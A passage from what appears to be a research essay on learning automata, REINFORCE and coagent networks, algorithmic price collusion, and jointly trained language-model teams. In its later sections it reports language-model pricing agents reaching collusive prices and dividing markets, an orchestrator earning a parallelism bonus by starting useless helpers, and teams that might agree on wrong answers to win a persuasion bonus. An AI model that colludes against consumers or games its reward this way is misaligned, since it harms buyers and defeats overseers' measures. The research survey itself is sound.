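The guarantee is weaker when several agents act in each state. *Decentralized Learning in Markov Games* (Vrancx, Verbeeck and Nowé, 2008) extended the scheme to this case and showed that, under the same assumption about visiting states, it converges to a pure equilibrium between the agents' policies. The result could not guarantee the best equilibrium, because a system with one state and two agents can be the climbing game, where (b, b) is an equilibrium but not the best one. Tilak and Mukhopadhyay proposed a variant in which automata may communicate only with others in the same state. This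 allows communication where it is needed, since only choices made within one state can interact arbitrarily.

### Units that learn from a broadcast reward

The units of a neural network also act together on every decision. A unit receives numbers from the environment or from other units, weights them, and passes on an output. A teacher who knows the right answer can correct the output units. The hidden units, whose outputs go only to other units, are harder to train because nobody knows in advance what they should compute.

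Barto and Anderson (1985), in *Structural Learning in Connectionist Systems*, suggested making every unit a reinforcement learner and sending all of them the same evaluation of the network's behaviour. They saw the units as self-interested agents and the network as a team, an idea they credit to Harry Klopf, who had proposed that neurons seek their own pleasure. Barto developed the idea further the same year in *Learning by Statistical Cooperation of Self-Interested Neuron-Like Computing Elements*. As in any team, each unit's rewards depend on the other units and change as they learn.

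Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved that these separate learners nevertheless climb the network's expected reward. In the simplest case, unit i adds up its weighted inputs, s_i = Σ_j w_ij · x_j, and fires with probability p_i = 1/(1 + e^(−s_i)). Its output y_i is 1 if it fires and 0 if it does not. After the network acts, every unit receives the same reward r and changes its weights by

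Δw_ij = α · r · (y_i − p_i) · x_j,

where α is the step size. If a unit that did something unlikely receives a high reward, its weights move a long way towards doing it again. Williams called the family of such rules REINFORCE. For a unit that has no inputs and adjusts its firing probability directly, one member of the family is linear reward-inaction with two actions. The teams of automata in the earlier theorems are thus REINFORCE networks without any connections.

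### Why the separate updates add up

Let y stand for the outputs of all the units on one trial, and let P(y) be its probability for a given input. The expected reward is the sum of P(y) · r(y) over all possible y. A change in one weight w alters only the probabilities, so

∂E[r]/∂w = Σ_y r(y) · ∂P(y)/∂w = E[ r · ∂ log P(y)/∂w ].

The last step holds because the derivative of P is P times the derivative of log P. A network can therefore estimate the slope of its expected reward from its own random behaviour by multiplying the reward it received by ∂ log P(y)/∂w.

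This would still need central calculation if ∂ log P(y)/∂w involved the whole network. But each unit draws its output using only its own inputs and weights, so P(y) is a product with one factor per unit, and its logarithm is a sum:

log P(y) = log P(y₁ | inputs of unit 1) + … + log P(y_N | inputs of unit N).

Each weight of unit i appears in only one of these terms, so the other terms have a derivative of zero with respect to it. For a unit of the kind above, the remaining derivative is (y_i − p_i) · x_j. Unit i's update to that weight is therefore, on average, α times the slope of the whole network's expected reward with respect to the weight. Together, the updates form an unbiased estimate of the gradient, the list of all these slopes, even though no unit calculates anything about another.

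Williams's general theorem also holds when each weight has its own positive learning rate. The average update then no longer points in the steepest direction, but it still points uphill.

### Noise, and where the climb ends

An estimate can be right on average and still be nearly useless on a single trial. If N units without inputs each fire with probability 1/2, and the reward is the share that fire, the slope for one unit is 1/(4N). Its update, however, is usually close to plus or minus 1/4, because the reward is usually close to 1/2 and the unit is equally likely to have fired or not. With 100 units, it takes about 40,000 trials before the average update is twice its standard error.

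Subtracting a typical reward from r reduces the number of trials needed and, as with learning automata, leaves the average update unchanged. With 1/2 subtracted, the same 100 units need about 400 trials. Williams allows for such a baseline in the definition of REINFORCE and notes that it is generally believed to improve performance, though the theorem gives no reason to prefer one baseline to another. The baseline removes the constant part of the reward but not the part that varies with the other 99 units, so the number of trials still grows in proportion to N. A difference reward in this example is 1/N if the unit fires and 0 if it does not, and with it four trials would be enough for a network of any size.

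The other limit is that the learners can settle at a local maximum, however many trials they run, because their updates follow the slope and the slope is zero there. If the writer and the reader, with payoffs of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, are REINFORCE units that both start with a 0.3 probability of choosing "new", they end at (old, old), as the automata did. Barto and Anderson accepted this limit in 1985, noting that following a gradient may lead only to a local optimum, but that global searches may be too slow for large networks.

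Mislabelled training examples also weaken the reward signal. In Sastry and Thathachar (1999), in *Learning automata algorithms for pattern classification*, cooperating automata look for the rule that misclassifies the fewest examples, and some of the labels they learn from may be wrong. Suppose there are two classes, the reward is 1 when the team's answer matches the label, and a share η of the labels is wrong at random. A rule that is right with probability a then earns

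a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η = η + (1 − 2η) · a.

For any noise level η below one half, the best rule still has the highest expected reward, so the noise does not change the team's objective. In an experiment included in their 2002 survey, Thathachar and Sastry used noise levels of 20 and 40 per cent with measurements of iris flowers. These levels shrink the difference in expected reward between two rules to 60 and 20 per cent of its value with correct labels, so telling the rules apart with the same confidence takes at least 2.8 and 25 times as many examples, respectively.

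### Coagents

Williams's main theorem covers tasks in which the reward follows a single action. In 2011, Philip Thomas and Andrew Barto extended the idea to agents that act over time in a Markov decision process, and called the units coagents, short for conjugate agents. Each coagent learns independently, with the other coagents as part of its environment. If every coagent follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient of its own long-run reward, the whole network follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the network's long-run reward.

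*Asynchronous Coagent Networks* (Kostas, Nota and Thomas, 2019) identifies two gaps in the 2011 proof. The proof covered only two coagents, and it did not show that a coagent in the network faces the decision process defined to represent its surroundings. The 2019 paper supplies the missing steps and proves that such networks converge to locally optimal policies. Its version allows loops and lets coagents act at different times or speeds. For example, one coagent could choose a goal every hundred steps while others choose a movement at every step.

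This freedom does not reduce the noise. Kostas, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Coagent Networks*, tested how serious the noise is on a simulated four-legged "ant" that has to learn to walk. The policy network had 40 coagents and was trained without backpropagation, the standard method for neural networks, which passes derivatives backwards from layer to layer. Of the coagents, 32 each sent a single bit to the other eight, which controlled the legs. The network had about 10,000 weights, but each coagent made only one random choice at a time, so the learning signal had to be divided among 40 choices rather than 10,000.

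Over 100 runs, the coagents reached an average score of 4,187. The researchers judged that an ant scoring 2,600 walks reasonably well. Networks trained by backpropagation with PPO, a popular algorithm, averaged 5,742. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the broadcast reward, because PPO trains on the same data several times and has many engineering refinements, whereas the coagents used each piece of data once. The results show that 40 coagents with a common signal can manage a task with 111 input numbers, but not how well thousands of coagents would do.

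### Paying hidden units in outgoing weight

In *Learning by Competition of Self-Interested Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung (2020) gave each hidden unit its own reward, while the output unit still learns from the reward r. A hidden unit's reward is v · Δv, where v is the vector of its outgoing weights (the weights that other units put on its output) and Δv is their latest change. This reward is positive when the weights grow in size. The output unit updates first, and the changes to its weights determine the rewards for the layer below. That layer then updates, and the process repeats back to the first layer.

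The units that receive a hidden unit's output increase their weights on it if it helps the network and reduce them toward zero if it is noise. Let f(v) be the network's expected reward when the hidden unit has outgoing weights v. On average, the change in those weights, Δv, points along the slope of f, so the unit's average reward under Chung's rule is proportional to v · ∇f(v). For small weights, v · ∇f(v) is close to f(v) − f(0), the difference between having the unit and disconnecting it. Chung's rule therefore gives the unit an approximate difference reward without running the network a second time.

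The approximation gets worse as the weights grow. Chung proved that the error is of the order of the squared size of the outgoing weights, and remarks that misalignment is therefore more severe for more successful units. Suppose, for example, that a unit has one outgoing weight v and that its firing adds v − v²/2 to the expected reward. At v = 0.1, firing adds 0.095, and the unit's own reward for it is proportional to 0.09. At v = 1, firing adds 0.5, but the unit gets no reward for it because the weight has reached its best value and stopped growing. Chung recommends shrinking all weights slightly at every step to keep them small. This also makes the units compete, since the layer above then has only a limited amount of weight to distribute among them.

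Chung compared training methods on networks with 64 and 32 hidden units. The tasks were to report the one input bit that the other inputs point to (multiplexer), balance a pole, swing up a jointed arm, and land a spacecraft. The scores are averages over all of training in ten runs, and higher is better:

| How the hidden units learn | Multiplexer | Pole | Arm | Landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 0.29 | 164 | −134 | −94 |
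| Shared reward, with exploration switched off at random | 0.28 | 364 | −112 | −66 |
| Growth of outgoing weights | 0.81 | 390 | −97 | 111 |
| Backpropagation, same on/off units | 0.76 | 421 | −99 | 48 |
| Backpropagation, ordinary units | 0.84 | 412 | −92 | 72 |

On the pole task, switching off some units' exploration closes most of the gap, which fits the explanation that units disturb each other, but it has no effect on the multiplexer task. Chung then varied the network's size on that task. With a shared reward, the network did best at a quarter of the original size, with 16 and 8 hidden units, and got worse as it grew. With outgoing weights or backpropagation, larger networks did better.

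Chung's method is partly centralized, because the rewards must pass back through the layers in the right order, as derivatives do in backpropagation. A version that updates all layers in parallel did about as well on the pole task, scoring 373, but scored only 39 on the landing task.

### The Tsetlin machine

A Tsetlin machine is a classifier that takes true-or-false inputs and is made of Tsetlin's automata, which store only a numbered state. Shafik, Rahman and colleagues (2023) describe how it learns in *Energy-frugal and Interpretable AI Hardware Design using Learning Automata*. The machine contains many clauses, each a list of conditions such as "pixel 12 is on and pixel 40 is off". Each clause has one automaton for every possible condition, which controls whether the clause includes that condition. For images of handwritten digits with 784 black-or-white pixels, each clause needs 1,568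 automata, one for "on" and one for "off" at each pixel. A clause is true when all its included conditions hold. For each class, half the clauses vote for it when they are true and the other half vote against it.

The automata do not receive the machine's accuracy as a reward. A fixed table sets the chances of a reward and a penalty. For a clause that votes for the class, the table works as follows, with s a number above 1 that the designer chooses:

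1. The example belongs to the class, the clause is true, and the automaton's condition holds. With probability (s − 1)/s, the automaton gets a reward if it included the condition and a penalty if it left it out.
2. The example belongs to the class, but the clause is false or the condition does not hold. With probability 1/s, the automaton gets a penalty if it included the condition and a reward if it left it out.
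3. The example does not belong to the class, but the clause is true. Every automaton that left out a condition that fails on this example gets a penalty, because including it would have made the clause false.

In all other cases nothing happens.

To see what these payoffs lead to, count a reward as 1 and a penalty as −1. Let an example belong to the class exactly when x is true, which is half the time, and set s = 4. One clause has two automata, for the conditions "x" and "not x". A clause with no conditions counts as true. The table gives the average payoff of the "x" automaton, then that of the "not x" automaton:

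| | "Not x" left out | "Not x" included |
|---|---|---|
| "x" included | 0.375, 0.125 | −0.125, −0.125 |
| "x" left out | −0.875, 0.125 | −0.375, −0.125 |

One automaton does better by including "x" and the other by leaving out "not x", regardless of what the other automaton does. The only equilibrium is therefore the clause "x", which classifies every example correctly.

For any clause, the same table gives a general condition. Let Y be the share of all examples that belong to the class. Let A be the share that belong to it and satisfy the clause with the new condition included, and B the share that do not belong to it and that only the new condition keeps out. Including the condition pays better exactly when

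2A + B > 2Y/s.

If the condition excludes nothing, B is zero, and the condition is worth including only if the clause still covers more than a fraction 1/s of the class. A small s therefore favours short, general clauses, while a large s allows long, specific ones. In tests on the iris flower dataset, Shafik and colleagues reached over 93 per cent accuracy after three passes through the data with s = 1.2 and feedback to many clauses at once. With s = 18 and feedback to few clauses, the machine needed 100 passes to reach comparable accuracy.

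The 2018 paper *The Tsetlin Machine* makes the stronger claim that the equilibria of the game correspond to the most accurate formulas, so learning has no inferior optima. With payoffs counted as above, this can fail for a single clause. Suppose an example belongs to the class when x is true and z is false, with all four combinations equally likely. The clause "x and not x" is never true, so it misses the whole class. At s = 4, the two automata that include these terms each average −0.0625. Leaving out "x" would give −0.44 and leaving out "not x" would give −0.19, so neither automaton gains by changing alone, and the clause is an equilibrium in payoffs. The automata will still move away from it, because they react to individual rewards and penalties rather than to average payoffs. Here they receive only penalties, and each penalty moves them back towards the other action.

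### How such training compares with backpropagation

Backpropagation calculates how each weight affected the result on a given example, so one unit's update contains no noise from the random choices of the others. *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (Inoue, 2026) reports experiments from a 2023 thesis that test how well a network can learn to recognise handwritten digits without this information. The method adds a small random number to every weight at once, measures how much the network's error changes, and moves the weights along the random change if the error fell and against it if the error rose. Each of the roughly 80,000 weights learns from its own random change and the change in error, which is the same for all of them. The random changes to the other weights therefore add noise to each weight's update, as the random actions of other units do in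 REINFORCE.

After ten passes through the 60,000 training images, the network classified 90.2 per cent of new images correctly, compared with 97.4 per cent for backpropagation. It reached about 97 per cent after 450,000 updates on batches of 4,000 images, which amounts to 30,000 passes, or 3,000 times as many as backpropagation needed. Inoue concludes that the earlier, lower scores did not reflect a limit on what the rule can learn. That seems right for this network, which had one hidden layer. A network with five hidden layers reached only 73.1 per cent after ten passes. With batches of 4,000, its accuracy improved for a while and then collapsed, and the deeper networks never matched backpropagation.

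Researchers who want local learning rules have been moving away from a single broadcast reward. *Unipolar Neuron Networks Trained by Recirculation for Reward-Based Continual Learning* (2026) describes a network of spiking units that first used a REINFORCE rule. Its designers later replaced that rule with recirculation, in which a second pass through the network guides the weight changes. Others divide a network into modules and give each its own objective, which saves memory. According to *Replacement Learning* (2026), cutting a network into too many such modules can leave them poorly coordinated, particularly on large image datasets such as ImageNet, where the modules have to combine what they detect.

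REINFORCE is still widely used, but mostly in a form that avoids the problem. Kostas and colleagues observe that Williams meant it for networks of random units, while later researchers have mainly applied it to networks of deterministic ones. In such an agent, only the final choice of action is random. REINFORCE estimates how that choice should change, and backpropagation calculates the corresponding change to each weight. The number of units then no longer adds to the noise, because the units are no longer separate learners.

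## What happens when the learners are pricing algorithms or language-model agents?

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two learning automata that learn in small steps very probably end up defecting, because defection earns each of them more whatever the other does. Two sellers of similar goods face nearly the same game. They would both earn more by charging high prices, but each can gain by undercutting the other. Yet in simulations, pricing programs that learn by trial and error, each using only its own profit as feedback, often settle at high prices. This may benefit the sellers, but not a marketplace operator who relies on competition to keep prices low.

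The automata theorems assume that each learner has a short, fixed list of actions and remembers nothing from earlier rounds except its probability of choosing each action. They also assume that the reward rule stays the same and that no learner has a model of the others. Pricing algorithms break some of these assumptions, and language-model agents can break all of them.

### Sellers that learn high prices

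*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two sellers, each with a unit cost of 1 and a choice of 15 prices between about 1.43 and 1.97. If the sellers competed only once, the equilibrium price would be about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93.

Each seller is a Q-learner whose state is the pair of prices from the previous round. There are 15 possible prices, so there are 225 states, and the seller keeps an estimate for each price in each state. It updates these estimates by the same rule as Arslan and Yüksel's learners, with profits in place of costs. In round t it picks a random price with probability e^(−βt), and otherwise the price with the highest estimate. In the main experiment the learning rate is 0.15, the weight δ on future profits is 0.95, and β is 0.000004, so after 100,000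 rounds a seller still picks a random price about two thirds of the time. A session ends when neither seller's preferred prices have changed for 100,000 rounds.

Calvano and colleagues measured the profit gain, which is 0 per cent at the competitive profit and 100 per cent at the monopoly profit. They ran 1,000 sessions per setting:

| Market | Average profit gain (%) |
|---|---|
| Two sellers | 85 |
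| Three sellers | 64 |
| Four sellers | 56 |
| Two sellers, 100 possible prices | 70 |
| Two sellers, demand varies at random | 70 to 80 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | under 60 |

Part of the fall with more sellers occurs because their larger tables of estimates need more exploration. When they explored more, three sellers reached about 75 per cent.

A smaller version of the market makes the comparison with automata easier. den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, kept only the competitive price and the monopoly price. A seller's profit per round is then:

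| | Rival: high | Rival: low |
|---|---|---|
| Own price: high | 0.338 | 0.118 |
| Own price: low | 0.368 | 0.223 |

The low price earns more in both columns. Under the mean dynamics, two automata that start with even odds of choosing either price and use a step size of 0.01 would take about 5,000 rounds to reduce the probability of choosing the high price to 1 per cent.

A seller with a memory can base its price on what happened in the previous round. Suppose both sellers follow the rule "charge the high price if our last prices were equal, and the low price if they differed". A seller that undercuts once gains 0.030 in that round. In the next round both charge the low price, which costs it 0.115, or 0.109 after discounting. Then both return to the high price. Undercutting doesn't pay, so the pair is at an equilibrium with high prices. Many economists reserve "collusion" for high prices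 sustained by the threat of this kind of punishment.

The automata results allow for this. If each seller had one automaton per state, the extension by Vrancx, Verbeeck and Nowé would apply, and the sellers' policies would reach a pure equilibrium, possibly one with high prices. But the guarantee requires the sellers to keep visiting every state. Once two sellers stop exploring and repeat the same pair of prices, they never see the other 224 states again. High prices could therefore be an equilibrium sustained by a threat, or the result of learning that stopped too soon.

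### The evidence for punishment

Calvano and colleagues tested directly for a threat of retaliation. After a session converged, they forced one seller to cut its price for one round to the level that would earn it the most in that round. The other seller then cut its price too, and both prices climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the forced cut reduced that seller's overall profit.

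After a small forced cut, both sellers next set prices below the level of the cut. Calvano and colleagues argue that this would be unlikely if the system were simply returning to its resting point. They also found that sellers that had no memory or gave little weight to the future priced almost competitively. With a discount factor of δ = 0.35, the profit gain was only 16 per cent, and up to 12 points of that could come from the coarse grid of prices. In about half of the main sessions, each seller was playing a best response to the other along the path they actually followed.

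### High prices without a memory

In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) found that simulated sellers charged high prices even though they could not punish each other for undercutting. The two sellers are Q-learners that have no memory of past prices and give no weight to future profit. They sell identical goods, with a unit cost of 2, to customers who will pay up to 10, and the lower-priced seller gets all the sales. The equilibrium price is just above 2, but in 100 runs the median final price was 8.34 and the lowest was 5.06.

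These learners always choose the price with the highest estimated earnings, and they try many prices only because their estimates start out far too high. At a shared price of 8.34, each earns 3.17 per round. A seller could earn about 6.24 by undercutting slightly, but its estimate for the lower price has already fallen below 3.17 because it tried that price in rounds when the rival charged even less and took every sale. It therefore never tries the lower price again or discovers that it would now earn more.

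Automata can get stuck in the same way when their steps are too large. As a remedy, Asker and colleagues tested giving learners more information. After each round, a second kind of learner calculated what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price and updated all its estimates. In all 100 runs, the price settled at 2.13, an equilibrium price, after about 105 rounds. A seller needs to know the demand for its goods to do this exactly, but a cruder version that used only the fact that higher prices reduce sales also lowered prices a great deal. Random experimentation lowered them less. Adding sellers also lowered prices, and with five sellers they ended up close to the competitive level.

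### When smaller steps do not help

Continued exploration and small steps can help automata avoid these errors, but *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows that they can fail with Q-learners. Two Q-learners each hold 2 dollars and decide whether to put them into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the learners split it equally. If both contribute, each gets 2g. If neither does, each gets 2. If only one contributes, it gets g and the other gets 2 + g. Each learner therefore earns more by keeping its money, whatever the other does.

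The learners have no memory of past rounds and explore at a fixed rate ε. While both contribute, each occasionally tries keeping its money and earns more, so its estimate of the payoff from keeping rises. Eventually one of them switches. Contributing now pays the other one poorly, so it soon switches too. Once both keep their money, the estimate for keeping falls quickly because they choose it in nearly every round. They rarely try contributing, so the estimate for contributing still mostly reflects the time when both contributed. It is soon the higher of the two again, and they go back to contributing.

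Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling". For learners that start with identical estimates, they calculated how much exploration rules it out:

ε ≥ 1 − √((2 − g)/g).

Exploring in 18 per cent of rounds is enough at g = 1.2, but 67 per cent is needed at g = 1.8. With g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, learners that start in the cooperative basin prefer to contribute about 99 per cent of the time, according to the formula.

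This result departs further from the automata theorems than the lock-in of Asker and colleagues does. Automata with tiny steps follow their mean dynamics, which eliminate an action that is always worse. Banchio and Mantegazza also take the limit of tiny steps, but cooperation survives in their limiting equations. The results differ because of the Q-learner's update rule, which changes an estimate only when the learner takes the corresponding action. The estimate for a rarely used action therefore reflects the rival's past behavior, even if the learner has no memory of past prices. If the designer makes every estimate change at the same speed, or supplies the payoffs of the actions not taken, the learners stop choosing the inferior action.

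Neither of these studies fully explains the 2020 results of Calvano and colleagues, whose sellers priced almost competitively when they had no memory. Those sellers explored heavily at first and then less and less, whereas the learners in Asker and colleagues' basic experiment did not explore at random. Memory evidently contributed to the high prices in the 2020 market, but it is still unclear whether it did so by making threats possible.

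### Looking inside the learned strategies

With two prices and one round of memory, there are only 256 pairs of strategies, so den Boer and colleagues could examine them all. When sellers explore little, three pairs are equilibria. In one, both sellers always charge the low price. In another, each charges the high price only if both did so in the previous round. In the third, both follow the rule described above, charging the high price after equal prices and the low price after unequal ones.

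In 1,000 simulated runs, 41 per cent ended at the third pair, 2.4 per cent at the second and 3.6 per cent at the first. The remaining 53 per cent ended at pairs of strategies that are not equilibria but may still lead to high prices.

The calculation also explains why learning takes so long. The third pair is an equilibrium only once exploration has fallen below 29 per cent, which in these runs happened after about 12,300 rounds. From then on, two sellers that both prefer the low price can learn that the high price pays only if they both explore it in the same round. The chance of this is about 2 per cent per round at first and less than 0.01 per cent by round 40,000, so sellers that haven't found the high price by then probably never will.

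den Boer and colleagues also objected to the forced price cut as a test. They showed that strategies that are not collusive can produce the same pattern of falling and recovering prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, examined this point in the original market with 15 prices. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers, switched learning off, and ran several tests on the finished strategies:

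| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one seller to cut its price for a round | The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and the cut lost money in 946 |
| Force one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level | The rival's price fell in 960 pairs |
| Pair each seller with a program that charges a high price until someone undercuts it, then a low one for ever | 1,577 of 2,048 sellers undercut it within four rounds |
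| Pair sellers from different training runs | The price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13 |
| Calculate the best possible response to each seller's partner | It would raise discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average |

The price index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. The first result repeats the 2020 finding. The second is hard to reconcile with a threat meant to keep prices up, although a strategy that treats every departure as a breach could also produce it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso explain both results by the structure of the strategies. In 914 of the pairs, all 225 combinations of prices eventually lead to the same price or the same cycle of prices, so prices recover from any disturbance. With random tables of estimates, prices also recovered after 70 per cent of disturbances, though more slowly.

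The last result bears most directly on whether the sellers are at an equilibrium. A single price cut followed by a return to the old strategy usually loses money, but a planned series of deviations would be profitable. The sellers never find such a plan because they have stopped exploring by the time it would work. Calvano and colleagues' 2020 paper had reported that sellers lost only 0.2 per cent on average by not playing the best response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that figure covers only one-step changes, but the 2020 paper describes it as a comparison with best responses, so the two results remain hard to reconcile. The two studies also trained the sellers differently. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained sellers with the original stopping rule, the gain from the best deviation fell to 10.4 per cent, though they did this for only five pairs.

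On balance, the evidence now favours incomplete learning as the main reason for the high prices in this market, but other settings may differ. Dou et al. (2025) simulated trading programs in a financial market and found that the source of their high profits depended on market conditions. When there was little random trading and many investors did not respond to information, the programs profited by learning strategies that a price change could trigger. Under other conditions, the profits came from a bias in how the programs learned.

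### From simulation to real markets

Learning in these simulations is very slow. A typical session at moderate settings took 850,000 rounds to converge. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that a million rounds is far too long even in a market where prices change about once an hour, since it would take 114 years. The same paper reports that more advanced algorithms can learn much faster to set collusive prices that are mutual best responses, though only in some runs.

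A firm could train its pricing program in advance, but the program would then face rivals it hadn't trained with. When Calvano and colleagues re-paired trained programs and let them keep learning, the profit gain dropped from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent. The new pairs recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time, but in a market that would still take tens of thousands of rounds at real prices.

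Some researchers also doubt that anyone would use these programs. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widely used in pricing, and cites work in which Q-learners with enough exploration did not collude. In the journal version of their paper, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) accept that Q-learners can learn collusive equilibria, but only over periods too long to matter to a firm. To collude, the sellers also have to use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment. They think this much coordination suggests that the firms would first need an explicit cartel agreement.

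Data from real markets are less reassuring. Asker and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by up to 38 per cent around the time stations appeared to adopt pricing algorithms. The researchers inferred which stations used algorithms and could not observe how the algorithms worked, so the study does not show that the algorithms learned to collude. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner (2025) compared learning algorithms with people in the same laboratory market. With two sellers, prices rose or stayed the same as algorithms replaced people. With three, algorithms weakened competition when most sellers used one and the human sellers were inexperienced.

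### Language models that set prices

A firm can also ask a language model to set its prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave several models this task in simulated markets, and the models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. Harmless-looking phrases in the instructions changed how high the prices went. The researchers analysed the models' behaviour and identified concern about price wars as one cause. They also found similar effects in auctions.

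The mechanism can't be the one that raises prices among Q-learners, because the models in these experiments aren't trained together. Their training is finished before the game starts, and their weights don't change during it. A model can adapt only through the record of past rounds in its prompt. Unlike an automaton, it also starts with an expectation of how a rival will react to a price cut. The automata theorems describe how probabilities change after rewards, so they don't apply to such an agent.

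Q-learners lose most of their coordination when paired with a partner from another training run, while language models reach high prices without ever having trained together. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) lists two practical barriers for older pricing programs, long training and the risk of exploitation by competitors, and treats language models as a test of what happens when those barriers are gone. More exploration and better updates can lower the prices Q-learners set, but a fixed language model has no updates to improve, so a firm or regulator would have to look at its instructions, its training data or the market's rules.

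Learners can also avoid competition by dividing a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several products to sell, and they divided the products between them. Banchio and Mantegazza found that simple learners can split advertising keywords similarly. A regulator who saw only the divided market could not tell which process had produced it.

### Teams of language models with one reward

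The automata results become relevant again when developers train several language models together on a shared reward. The models are then a team in the same sense as the writer and the reader. If each model follows an unbiased estimate of its own policy gradient, Williams's argument applies, and on average the updates move in a direction that increases the team's expected reward. This holds even though each action is a whole passage of text, which makes the number of possible actions enormous, and each model's input contains what the others wrote. The argument doesn't guarantee that the team will reach the best outcome.

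In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and Guo (2025) trained language models to solve problems by discussion. Each model first writes its own answer, and the models then discuss the answers over several turns. A verifier scores the result for correctness, with a bonus for discussion that corrects or persuades. Training the models together improved their joint performance, including on kinds of problem they had not trained on. Training models individually was not enough to produce effective collaboration.

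This fits the theory, since a model trained alone has no incentive to adapt to a partner that is learning to use its contributions. But with the bonus, the team optimizes the verifier's score rather than correctness alone. If persuasion earns a reward, a team could raise its score by agreeing more readily on wrong answers. The reported gains suggest that this did not dominate in the tasks tested.

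### Why one model falls idle

In some jointly trained teams, one model does nearly all the work. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) documents this in ReMA, a system in which one model plans and monitors the reasoning and another carries it out. The reasoning model often produced blank output at intermediate steps, so the planning model had to do the reasoning too, and the final answers were often wrong.

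The researchers measured how much each step influenced the reasoning that followed, in three versions of the system. After joint training, the reasoning model contributed far less than the planning model, whereas their contributions had been less uneven before. Joint training was therefore the main source of the problem, and instructions that discouraged trivial answers only partly helped.

Researchers knew of "lazy agents" before language models. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how one agent learns something useful first, after which the other's experiments mostly spoil the result, so the second learns to do nothing. A small game shows how this works. Let a solver either work alone or rely on its partner's notes, while the partner either writes notes or leaves the page blank. The table gives the team's success rate:

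| | Partner: blank | Partner: notes |
|---|---|---|
| Solver: works alone | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Solver: uses notes | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Notes slightly distract a solver that works alone. Both (alone, blank) and (uses notes, notes) are modes. If the two learners are automata that each start with equal probabilities on their two actions, the mean dynamics lead to the better mode. But if the solver starts with only a 5 per cent chance of using notes, blank pages earn slightly more on average than notes do, and the pair ends in the worse mode, at 0.60. A language model already has strong tendencies when joint training begins, so an even start is unlikely.

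Noise can also make a model idle. Suppose the model's contributions raise the team's success rate from 80 to 85 per cent. The team would need roughly 460 attempts with the contributions and 460 without them before the difference was twice its standard error. Until then, the model learns mostly from what its partner did.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, calls the problem "free-riding". That word suggests a motive to idle, which a shared reward alone does not create, because each model receives the full value of its own contribution. The motive appears when a model loses reward for its own effort. If a long contribution raises the success rate by 5 points but the developers subtract 0.08 from the model's reward for it, perhaps to save computing time, the model gets more reward by idling.

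The reset test can show whether the writer or the reader idles because its own reward favours idling. If training restarts with both models contributing well and one still drifts back to idling despite accurate estimates, its reward is the cause. Otherwise, a better starting point or a less noisy reward should help.

The survey also describes a failure in which the reward itself changes. Developers often use a language model as the verifier, and according to the survey, if it comes from the same family as the models in training, both can drift together until the score carries no information. The automata theorems give no guarantee once the reward rule drifts. A check that does not depend on a model's judgement avoids this problem, which is why CriticLean trains its critic on signals from the proof-checking language Lean.

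### Pipelines with a reward for each part

Many systems pass a task through several components, such as a search tool, a model that writes an answer and a model that checks it. Their developers may want to reward each component separately, because running the whole system for every small adjustment is expensive.

A separate reward can easily favour the wrong behaviour. The survey gives the example of an orchestrator, a model that divides a task among helper models. If the orchestrator receives a bonus for working in parallel, it can earn the bonus by starting helpers that do nothing useful. The automata results predict this. The bonus plays the same role as the writer's and the reader's private bonus for the old format, and learning climbs the sum of the bonus and the real objective. In PARL, the method behind the orchestrator of the Kimi language model, the reward has three terms:

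reward = performance + λ₁ · (parallel work) + λ₂ · (finishing).

The third term counters the useless helpers. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ change during training, and the developers have not published the exact schedule. Because the orchestrator's reward rule changes by design, the theorems again do not apply to it. MATPO and Agent Lightning, two other systems in the survey, base the reward for using a tool on the task's outcome as well as on whether the tool ran successfully.

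*Optimas* (2025) takes a more general approach. It gives each component its own local reward function and keeps these functions aligned with the performance of the whole system, so that improving a component's local score should also improve the final result. Wolpert and colleagues called this condition "factored". The components can be language models in training, tools, models available only through a paid service, or a selector that decides which model to use. On five tasks, the method outperformed the alternatives its developers tested, and they report that the local rewards agreed well with overall performance.

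Local rewards of this kind have to be updated as the other components change. Suppose a search tool can return short or long documents. With a weak answering model, the system succeeds 70 per cent of the time with short documents and 50 per cent with long ones, because the model loses track of long texts. After training, the model handles long documents better, and the system succeeds 70 per cent of the time with short documents and 90 per cent with long ones. A local reward based on the earlier results would still favour short documents. The search tool has the same problem as the writer did earlier, since its best action depends on a partner that is also learning.

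A system can settle into an inferior combination of behaviors even when the reward is perfectly aligned and up to date. If the answering model learns only from short documents, it may never become good at long ones, and the search tool will then do best by continuing to return short ones. The Optimas paper names larger systems as the next step, and those will have more such combinations.

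## When does it make sense to say that the whole has a goal of its own?

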